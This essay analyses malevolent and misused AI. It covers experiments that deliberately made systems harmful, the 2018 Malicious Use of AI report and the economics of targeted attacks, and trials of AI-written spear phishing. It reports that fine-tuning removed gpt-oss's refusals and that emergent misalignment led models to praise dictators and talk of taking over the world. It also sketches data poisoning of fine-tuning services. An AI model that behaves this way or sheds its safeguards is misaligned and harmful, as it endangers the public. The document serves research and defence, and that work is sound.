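Pistono and Yampolskiy write that it is important to understand how common attempts to build malevolent AI will be, but they give no figures. Torres judges that the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine school massacre would probably have pressed a doomsday button, as would an environmentalist who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010. These are guesses about people who are now dead, and although the teenagers attacked their school, the idea that their hatred extended to the whole world is Torres's.

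Torres admits that such examples may look anecdotal but argues that rare, anomalous people are the ones to worry about if one person can do enormous damage. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show how many there are. The world contains about eight people who would press the button if the rate is one in a billion, and about 8,000 if it is one in a million. Neither author's evidence favours one figure over the other.

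In 2018, Torres published a survey of people who had expressed a death wish for humanity or a wish to destroy civilisation. Such a survey can't provide a rate either. Knutsson pointed out in a comment on the forum LessWrong that a list of people who have expressed omnicidal urges leaves out those who keep quiet about them. It presumably also includes some who would never act.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a few of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. They are somewhat reassured that doing so would be difficult and would usually require several people who shared the same extreme belief. They think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term. But they acknowledge that direct evidence is impossible, because a successful attack would leave nobody to study it, and failed attempts may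 not resemble one that would succeed.

Governments have had dangerous tools for decades, and their record is a little better. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), there is no evidence that any state bioweapons programme directly tried to develop a weapon that would threaten humanity's existence, although deterrence could encourage one to do so. This fits Torres's view that states rarely want extinction. It is less reassuring about the surveillance and political control on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list, which states have often wanted.

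Once many people have access to a dangerous technology, accidents may be a greater danger than malice. Torres imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in a given decade. With these invented numbers, the chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later distinguished what dangerous people want from why they want it. Some want human extinction, while others want to kill much of the population, destroy civilisation or start an apocalyptic war. Torres also discussed the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe. A company that released a dangerous system to beat a competitor might bear most of the blame even if no one there wanted to hurt anyone.

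## Experiments that built harmful AI on purpose

Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote about how to create a malevolent AI but did not try to make one. The same year, two roboticists at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built something like one on a very small scale. They programmed a robot to help its partner win a game, then changed one line of code so that it made the partner lose. Other researchers have since made drug-discovery software and language models harmful in comparable experiments. These experiments test a claim that the early catalogues mostly asserted, that it is easy to turn a beneficial system into a harmful one.

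### A robot that gives bad advice

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, asked whether anyone able to build an ethical robot could also build an unethical one. They imagined a shell game in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a robot with X-ray vision helps its owner find it. In their laboratory version, two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall shared an arena with two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. One robot played the human and set off towards a button without knowing which was which, while the other played an assistant that knew.

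About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where each action would leave the two robots and gave each of them a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button. A robot that finished on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one that finished a metre away scored almost 1. The assistant then took the action with the best total, if the totals differed enough. One line of code determined whose score went into the total.

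| Score the assistant maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's | Pointed out the right button if she was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone |
| Its own | Walked to the right button itself, whatever she did |
| The human's, with the sign reversed | Pointed to the wrong button if she was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

The change worked in all three versions, though Vanderelst and Winfield show only three runs of each condition. Yampolskiy's hacker used the same method on the medical system, but this experiment carried it out on a real machine. The change was easy to make work because the designers had put all the robot's ethics into one number and had programmed the "human" to go wherever the assistant pointed. A real person would probably stop following the assistant after losing a few times.

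The competitive robot is weaker evidence than the aggressive one, because only the aggressive robot depended on a model of its victim. A robot that knows the right button and is programmed to get the reward can walk to that button, so it has little need for software that predicts what people will do.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017), a later paper that Winfield and Yampolskiy wrote with seven others, qualifies the result. It cites the robot experiment as a case of deliberately unethical AI, but adds that ethical and unethical behaviour "are not necessarily symmetrical". The opposite of helping is obvious in an arena with two buttons, but less so for a robot that looks after an old man. That robot might have a score that combines his comfort, his privacy and his medicine, and reversing the sign would produce a robot that harmed him haphazardly.

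Defenders gained little they could use. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and called for legislation instead. The check would make tampering harder after a sale, but it would not stop a malicious manufacturer, who would presumably run the server.

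### Norman

In 2018, researchers at the MIT Media Lab presented Norman, an image-captioning program that they called a psychopath and named after the killer in the film *Psycho*. They trained it on captions from a Reddit forum about death, then showed it inkblots like those psychologists use. Norman described a man being electrocuted in an inkblot that an ordinary captioning program described as birds on a branch.

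Norman is a vivid demonstration but poor evidence. An inkblot has no correct caption, so neither program could get one wrong. A program trained only on descriptions of death will describe death, because it has learned no other descriptions. The researchers didn't test whether the training affected anything other than captions, and Norman had no goals and could not act. They also trained it on grim material from the start rather than turning a beneficial system into a harmful one, so the experiment doesn't show how much bad data it takes to corrupt a working system, which a defender would need to know about data poisoning.

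### Drug-discovery software in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to propose new drugs. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that could threaten security. For that conference, the company considered how someone might misuse its software, and then tried misusing it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) described the result as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

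The software normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic, but the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The candidates included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina found the experience surreal because it was so ordinary. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

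This experiment supports the early claim better than the others do. The system was a commercial product that did useful work, and changing its objective was enough to redirect it. But its owners made the change, and they already had the software, the data and the training to use them. An outsider would have to acquire all three.

Nobody synthesised or tested the molecules either. The software rediscovered known weapons, which suggests its predictions had some value, but doesn't show that its prediction for any particular new structure was right. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre". He has a point, because a group that can't make the known weapons has little use for a list of new ones, and Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a well-known agent, without any help from AI.

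King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies, which could presumably restrict access to their models once they were aware of the danger. A later paper, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, considers restricting the data too. It distinguishes laypeople, committed small groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and states. It acknowledges that states may be able to reproduce the missing data and models, so censorship would work best against the people least able to make a weapon.

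### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. A company cannot recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker could undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new material. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release.

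They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Training the model to comply cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it would not answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored lower than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, on every in-house biology test but one, where it led by one point. In tests run with SecureBio, an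 outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. No version broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Many failures were unrelated to security and happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches.

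"Easily turned" can mean that a system becomes willing to do harm or that it becomes able to. OpenAI found it easy to make gpt-oss willing but hard to make it more able. An attacker can easily train away a model's refusals, but that doesn't teach the model to break into a network if it couldn't already. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers keep making their models more capable for legitimate reasons. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

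OpenAI was also judging its own product. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and this helped the company decide to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and some of their measurements were noisy, so a better attacker might get further. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that its release would add only a little danger, though they acknowledge that the small increases from many releases could add up to a large one.

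Still, this is probably the most useful experiment for defenders. Developers had usually tested whether the model they released would refuse, which is weak evidence of what it could do after an attacker altered it. Now they have a way to measure that before release, while they can still decide not to release the model. They also learned that one precaution had disappointing results. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without that precaution.

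### Bad code and bad characters

OpenAI's altered models would obey a malicious user but had no harmful aims of their own. Jan Betley and colleagues produced something closer to malevolent AI in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The result was accidental, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and talked about taking over the world.

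This happened in 20% of answers to eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had picked those questions afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The original model had apparently learned something about the sort of person who gives people unsafe code without telling them.

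OpenAI researchers soon found that the code wasn't essential. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

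Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They found a pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", that is normally most active when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in an unaltered GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the altered models suppressed them. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, including villains, and that training it to give bad advice makes the villains more prominent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web pages about villains and domination.

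Researchers still dispute how often the effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested. The two results are compatible because the two open models among those four also had more than 200 billion weights.

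Small models can still become misaligned, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The comparison with the security course also doesn't always give the same result. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it on a model with 14 billion weights and found malicious answers slightly more common after training on the educational version.

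A single percentage can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Nearly all these figures measure what a model writes in reply to a question, not whether it plans to hurt anyone.

These experiments support the early claim in an unexpected way. Yampolskiy's hacker had to find the right sign in the right formula, but here nobody had to specify an evil goal or even know where the model stored its goals. However, a model that behaves well in 94% of its answers is an unreliable tool for a saboteur. Wang and colleagues thought someone might still exploit the effect by giving a company's fine-tuning service wrong but innocent-looking data that its filters would miss.

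Researchers have found several possible remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly malicious. In five of seven cases, stopping training early prevented the broader malice while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This never worked as well for medical advice, where the harmful lesson was too similar to the behaviour they were measuring. Wang and colleagues found that retraining GPT-4o on a few hundred good examples removed almost all the malicious answers. They also found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Developers could therefore use it as an early warning.

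Some of these remedies may be less dependable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an apparently instant recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Nadaf prevented the malicious answers completely by blocking the relevant patterns during training, but the model then also failed to learn the narrow task.

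All of this helps most when the person doing the training is careless, or when a company that can inspect the result runs the training for a customer it doesn't trust. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights and wants a malevolent system can ignore the warning and keep training.

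## The 2018 malicious use report: how AI was expected to change attacks

In 2018, before most of the experiments with deliberately harmful AI, Brundage and colleagues asked more broadly how crime, terrorism and repression would change once AI became cheap and common. They wrote little about malevolent AI. The attackers they described were people and governments who wanted to make money, gain power or kill someone, and who used AI because it saved them work.

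### A workshop on bad actors

On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants included Yampolskiy, as well as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI. They began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences in small groups. Some met again the next day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants and to outside experts. The final version came out a year after the workshop and had 26 authors.

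The participants came mostly from universities, research institutes and AI companies. None listed a bank or police force as their affiliation, which may be why the published version contains so little about how criminals turn stolen data into money.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years, which meant until about early 2023. They also considered only intentional harm. This excluded mass unemployment, careless races between developers, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast for anyone to stop them, though the report calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". The report also mostly leaves out the concentration of power in a few organisations, which some people at the workshop thought was the biggest danger from AI. These limits made the subject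 manageable, but Brundage and colleagues could not then say whether misuse matters more than the dangers they set aside.

### Six properties of AI

The argument starts from six properties of AI that matter for security.

1. AI is dual-use, so work meant to help people can also help attackers.
2. AI systems are often efficient and scalable. An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. A scalable one can do the task many more times if its owner adds computing power or makes copies. Facial recognition software is both, because the same program can watch one camera or a thousand.
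3. AI systems can exceed human ability, as they already had in chess and Go.
4. They can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be there or look at the victim.
5. AI spreads quickly. Powerful computers and drones may be expensive, but researchers often publish their code, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks.
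6. AI systems have vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed. Attackers can use adversarial examples, poison the data a system learns from or exploit badly designed goals.

The efficiency came only after training. Machines still needed far more examples than humans to learn most tasks, so AI was expected to be more useful to criminals who repeated the same attack many times than to those who tried something new each time.

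### Three changes to the threats

Brundage and colleagues predict from these properties that, unless adequate defences are developed, existing threats will expand, new threats will appear, and the typical attack will change in character.

| Property | Existing threats | New threats | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Background to all | Background to all | Background to all |
| Efficiency and scalability | More attackers, attacks and targets | | More effective and more finely targeted |
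| Exceeding human ability | | Attacks no human could carry out | More effective |
| Anonymity and distance | More people willing to attack | | Harder to attribute |
| Rapid diffusion | More people able to attack | | |
| Unresolved vulnerabilities | | Attacks on AI systems | More often exploits flaws in AI |

Dual use drives no particular change, but it makes all of them harder to prevent.

The report's main example of an expanding threat is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one particular recipient, often while posing as a friend or colleague. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message. If software does some of the research and writing, people without the skill can begin spear phishing, and experienced criminals can do it more often. The attacker may not need to speak the victim's language.

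Anonymity and distance affect who is willing to attack. As evidence, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites military drone operators, who watch their targets on a screen and frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This shows that killing from far away still distresses people. It is reasonable to guess that they would kill more often if it didn't, but the example doesn't show that.

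New threats come partly from AI's ability to do things that people can't. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team could choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Some systems also have to act without orders. Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, could not receive commands once it had infected computers with no outside connection.

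Other new threats come from weaknesses in the AI systems that victims use. An image that fools one self-driving car can fool thousands that run the same software, whereas a human driver who misreads a sign crashes only one car. The worst case described in the report is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could turn them on civilians or their own side.

The third change overlaps a good deal with the first. Attacks become more effective and more finely targeted because AI reduces the effort that careful work takes, which is also why more people can attack more victims. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicts both that attackers will be "less discriminate in their choice of targets" and that their attacks will be more finely targeted. These predictions are compatible, because AI could help a swindler send a tailored message to everybody and could also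 help a government hunting its opponents hit only certain people.

The report's claim that AI would make attacks harder to attribute is less convincing. Hackers could already attack from a distance without AI, and an assassin who uses a robot still has to obtain one, which can leave evidence. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, someone hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, and investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam. The trail ends there because the buyer paid cash, which hid the killer's identity at least as well as AI did.

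### What a tailored attack costs

Brundage and colleagues expect AI to weaken an old trade-off between the scale and effectiveness of attacks. Spear phishing works better than ordinary phishing but takes skilled labour, because an attacker has to choose a worthwhile victim, study that person's contacts and write a plausible message. Ordinary phishing rarely works on any one recipient, but it is profitable because it reaches so many.

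An attack pays, on average, if the success rate times the value of a success exceeds the cost per target:

p × v > c, or equivalently v > c / p

Here p is the success rate, v is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of attacking one person, whether or not the attack works. The figures below are invented.

| Cost per target | Success rate | The attack pays if a success is worth more than |
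|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | $400 |
| $20 | 10% | $200 |
| $20 | 100% | $20 |
| $0.10 | 5% | $2 |

If each target costs $20, the criminal has to look for people with at least $400 to steal, but at ten cents almost anyone with a bank account will do. Making messages cheaper also matters more here than making them more persuasive. Even if every message succeeded, a criminal who spent $20 on each target couldn't profit from anyone with less than $20 to steal. An AI that wrote no better than a human swindler but cost much less could therefore expose far more people to attack than one that wrote brilliantly but cost as much as the swindler.

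### Why most people escaped

The trade-off was familiar to security economists before 2018. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which the 2018 report cites, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out to explain why most internet users come to no harm even though they neglect basic precautions. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports an example from his talk on the paper, in which a criminal with the equipment in place pays hardly more to send ten million phishing emails than five million. By contrast, an attack that needs an hour's work on each victim costs twice as much for twice as many victims.

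In Herley's model, an attacker's reward is the number of people reached, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average value of a victim. Suppose a mass attacker and a targeted attacker have the same budget, and the mass attacker reaches 100,000 times as many people. In one experiment he cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, which is 4.5 times as many. Even with that advantage, the targeted attacker needs victims worth about 22,000 times as much to match the mass attacker's reward.

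Some people are worth a targeted attack because wealth and fame are very unequal, but they are few, and the attacker must be able to identify them. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is mostly safe from targeted attacks because attacking them isn't worth the trouble.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. That was true when people had to do the searching, but software that searched a million public profiles might find many of the names cheaply.

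Herley's model therefore supports the 2018 forecast and makes it more worrying. If AI makes tailored attacks scalable, people who have always been careless with their passwords will lose the protection they had because attacking them individually took more time than it was worth.

Under the model, tailoring may also have to be very cheap to pay off. Slides on Herley's paper cite a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, or $0.000008 per email. The same $2,800 would pay for an hour of minimum-wage labour on each of 386 victims. If tailoring made 4.5 times as many people respond, it would bring in an extra $0.000028 per email. Automated tailoring at ten cents a message would therefore have cost that campaign thousands of times more than it brought in.

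The $2 threshold in the table is so low partly because it assumes a 5% success rate. Herley cites real spam that infected roughly one computer for every 260,000 messages. If only one tailored message in 10,000 worked, tailoring at ten cents a message would be profitable only when a success was worth more than $1,000. The forecast depends on AI keeping most of a human swindler's persuasiveness as well as cutting the cost.

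### Costs that AI does not lower

Even a successful attack may not produce any money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that an attacker must also find suitable victims and turn access into cash, and that cashing out is the harder part of stealing from bank accounts. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money in their own accounts, often without knowing where it came from, and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. As a result, stolen bank passwords are so plentiful that they reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

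Suppose also that cashing out costs $150 per successful theft, another invented figure, and that AI doesn't change this cost. The threshold is then $150 plus c / p. When the cost of tailoring falls from $20 to ten cents, the smallest theft worth attempting falls from $550 to $152. That is a drop of about 72%, compared with 99.5% when the cost of cashing out is ignored.

A shortage of mules can matter more than their price. If a gang's mules can empty 50 accounts a week and 5% of its tailored messages succeed, it needs 1,000 messages a week, which cost $20,000 by hand or $100 with AI. Using AI makes the gang much richer, but it robs no more people than before. The profits may draw other gangs to compete for the same mules, so more passwords get stolen and each is worth less. Herley saw this happen with mass attacks, whose success lowered the value of what was stolen.

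Finding victims is easier to automate, though AI doesn't completely solve that problem either. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find signs that are 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If attacks are cheap enough to break even with one success in 2,000, the signs need to be only five times as common.

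AI might also get better at identifying promising victims, and Brundage and colleagues expect criminals to use it to estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay. But they note that AI does best at tasks with plenty of data on successful performance. An established gang has records of past victims to train on, while a new criminal has none. AI may therefore help experienced criminals more than newcomers, at least in choosing victims, which qualifies the prediction that many more people will take up such attacks.

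Some crimes avoid the cashing-out problem because the victim sends the money. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, can collect payment in bitcoin. A swindler who pretends to be a friend stranded abroad also gets paid directly, but in Herley's account the main effort in that scam is the long conversation with each victim. Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots to win people's trust through longer dialogues, which would reduce the swindler's effort.

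Attackers who don't want money don't need to cash out. A secret police force that wants a dissident's emails has succeeded once it can read them, and a propagandist has succeeded when people believe the lie. The forecast is therefore probably strongest for espionage, repression, propaganda and scams in which victims hand over their own money, and weakest for emptying bank accounts. For physical attacks, the attacker also has to buy drones and explosives, and better software doesn't remove that cost.

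### Attack and defence

Defenders can use cheap, scalable AI too. Brundage and colleagues discuss whether attackers or defenders might gain more in the medium term. They use this term for a period starting about five years after publication, when AI attacks and defences would both be common but would still need people. They say nobody can confidently predict the long-term outcome.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attackers' capabilities would grow significantly if researchers kept publishing as openly as they did in 2018. Restricting publication would hinder less capable attackers, but more capable ones could steal the code. Defenders could also use AI. Spam filters already protected millions of people at once, and police might use AI to detect plots early, which would be cheaper than guarding every possible target against drones. However, better policing would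 not protect people from attacks by their own government.

Governments and large companies would probably protect themselves first, because they have the most to lose and the most money. The authors infer from this that the largest harms, such as an attack on a site that holds weapons of mass destruction, are also the least likely. The same reasoning doesn't apply to crowded streets, which they elsewhere class as "soft targets".

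Small companies, poor states and individuals would depend on protection that others build into ordinary products. It might come from technology giants, which would then hold even more data and power, or from non-profits such as Mozilla, which offers its Firefox browser for free. Sometimes the victims can't fix the weakness themselves. If criminals take over thousands of badly secured household devices and use them to overwhelm a hospital's website, the hospital can't update those devices, and their owners may never notice.

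Defenders can also try to raise the attacker's costs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considers having companies offer AI as a central service and limit or charge for its use, to make mass spear phishing less profitable. With the invented figures above, a fee of $1 a message would raise the smallest worthwhile theft from $2 to $22. Honest users would also have to pay the fee, and criminals could avoid it by running their own copy of the software.

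According to the report, defences are likely to succeed where the solution is visible, needs little coordination and suits the people who must pay for it. The report expected that securing people against manipulation would be much harder than securing machines against hacking. It gives little argument for this, but notes that even cybersecurity experts can fall for spear phishing. An engineer can fix a software flaw by sending a patch to every copy, but there is no equivalent way to fix misplaced trust in people.

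They may have drawn the contrast too sharply, because machines and institutions do much to protect people without making them less gullible. A spam filter can block a scam message before anyone sees it, and a bank can reverse a transfer after someone has been deceived. Political manipulation is harder to undo, because no institution can give people back votes they cast after watching a forged video.

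If defences for people lagged behind attacks, the report predicted a steady run of small and medium attacks. Victims would seldom be able to prove who was responsible, and would have less and less reason to trust one another or their governments. Governments would also adopt the kinds of attack that proved hardest to stop. Any balance between attackers and defenders would probably be brief, since the technology would keep changing.

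Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the people it might affect.
- The field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, including "red teams" that attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

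These proposals are modest for such large dangers because the report was meant to start research on remedies rather than prescribe untested ones.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges "many disagreements" among its 26 authors that would last until more evidence arrived, but doesn't identify who disagreed about what. A reader can't tell, for example, whether all of them expected people to be harder to secure than machines. The report predicted that attempts at misuse would increase as AI spread, which was fairly safe, since criminals also adopt widely available technology. Its bolder forecasts have no probabilities attached and assume that adequate defences don't appear. If mass spear phishing had never arrived, its authors could have credited better spam filters.

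## The 2018 forecast for digital security

Brundage and colleagues divided their forecasts into digital, physical and political security. They defined digital security as keeping computer systems private, intact and available. In a survey they cite, 82% of decision-makers in eight countries reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills. Criminals also had trouble finding skilled staff, so both attackers and defenders had reason to automate.

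Most of their digital forecasts fall under four headings:

- **Social engineering**, which means tricking people rather than machines. Software would study a victim's online traces and write messages in the style of people the victim knew.
- **Discovery of software flaws.** Programs would learn from past flaws to find new ones faster.
- **Hacking.** Software would choose targets, avoid detection and adapt to what defenders did. It might eventually outperform human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time".
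- **Attacks on AI systems.** Attackers would poison the data that a system learns from, or copy a company's model by sending it many questions and studying the answers, which researchers call model extraction.

In one story from the 2018 forecast, Jackie manages a company's security robot and likes model trains. An AI system works out from her online profile that an advert for a train set would tempt her. When she opens the advertised brochure, hidden software steals her password. The AI only chooses what to advertise, while a freelancer writes the malicious code and the thieves offer the password for sale.

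### The evidence in 2018

Brundage and colleagues admitted that they knew of no publicly documented AI-based attacks, only experiments by researchers trying to improve security. They added that real attacks might be hard to recognise, because the victim of a fraudulent email sees the message but not how it was written. This also makes their forecasts hard to check.

The forecast's best example of automated phishing was SNAP_R, a program that Seymour and Tully, two researchers at the security company ZeroFox, presented in 2016 in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*. SNAP_R picked out promising targets on Twitter, wrote each a short post about something they often discussed, and attached a link. Training its neural network took five and a half days on a computer rented at 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total.

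SNAP_R sent posts to 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. According to the slides from Seymour and Tully's talk, 17% had clicked after two hours, and between 30% and 66% after two days. The range is wide because only 27 clicks clearly came from Twitter and some of the others may have come from bots, so 30% is the safer figure. Other researchers had reported click rates of 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing.

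Seymour and Tully also ran a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks (about 25%), while the program reached 819 and got 275 (about 34%). But the person was pasting messages under different hashtags, so the contest compared SNAP_R with a spammer, not a skilled spear phisher. Twitter also suited the program because its users were used to bad grammar and shortened links. An earlier program that wrote emails got only two responses from 41, which the researchers blamed on its odd English.

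The main evidence on hacking was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. For more than eight hours, seven machines attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million with 270,042 points, according to Communications of the ACM. The machines found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and one found a version of a bug so hard to detect that researchers had published papers on why software kept missing it.

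Mayhem then entered a tournament against human hackers and finished last of 15. DARPA (2016) had quoted its programme manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any other result "would be shocking". The machines had competed on an operating system that DARPA supplied for the contest, so their success didn't show that they could break into ordinary computers. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the poor result but still predicted rapid improvement.

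*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a survey in which 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The survey's original write-up, Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), makes a weaker claim, that 62% of 100 attendees saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks. That is not quite a prediction, since a year without such attacks would not have proved the respondents wrong. About 32% disagreed, according to TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks*. Cylance also had a commercial interest, since its own products used AI to detect threats, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* notes.

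*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in early 2018, cites working demonstrations and an obvious motive, but no known crime. The motive was probably the stronger evidence. The report describes Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which would have taken people a great deal of time.

### AI-written phishing in trials

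Language models solved SNAP_R's problem with English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched for information about each target and wrote a personal email. They tested it on 101 volunteers, mostly students and others connected with universities. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial at a German university with 7,741 employees. The table gives the share of people who clicked.

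| Type of email | 101 volunteers (2024) | 7,741 employees (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |

In the first trial, AI matched the human experts, but the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. In groups that small, one click changes the result by four percentage points. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger was less suspicious than usual. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates, but it is the journal version of the same trial, so it doesn't confirm the result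 independently.

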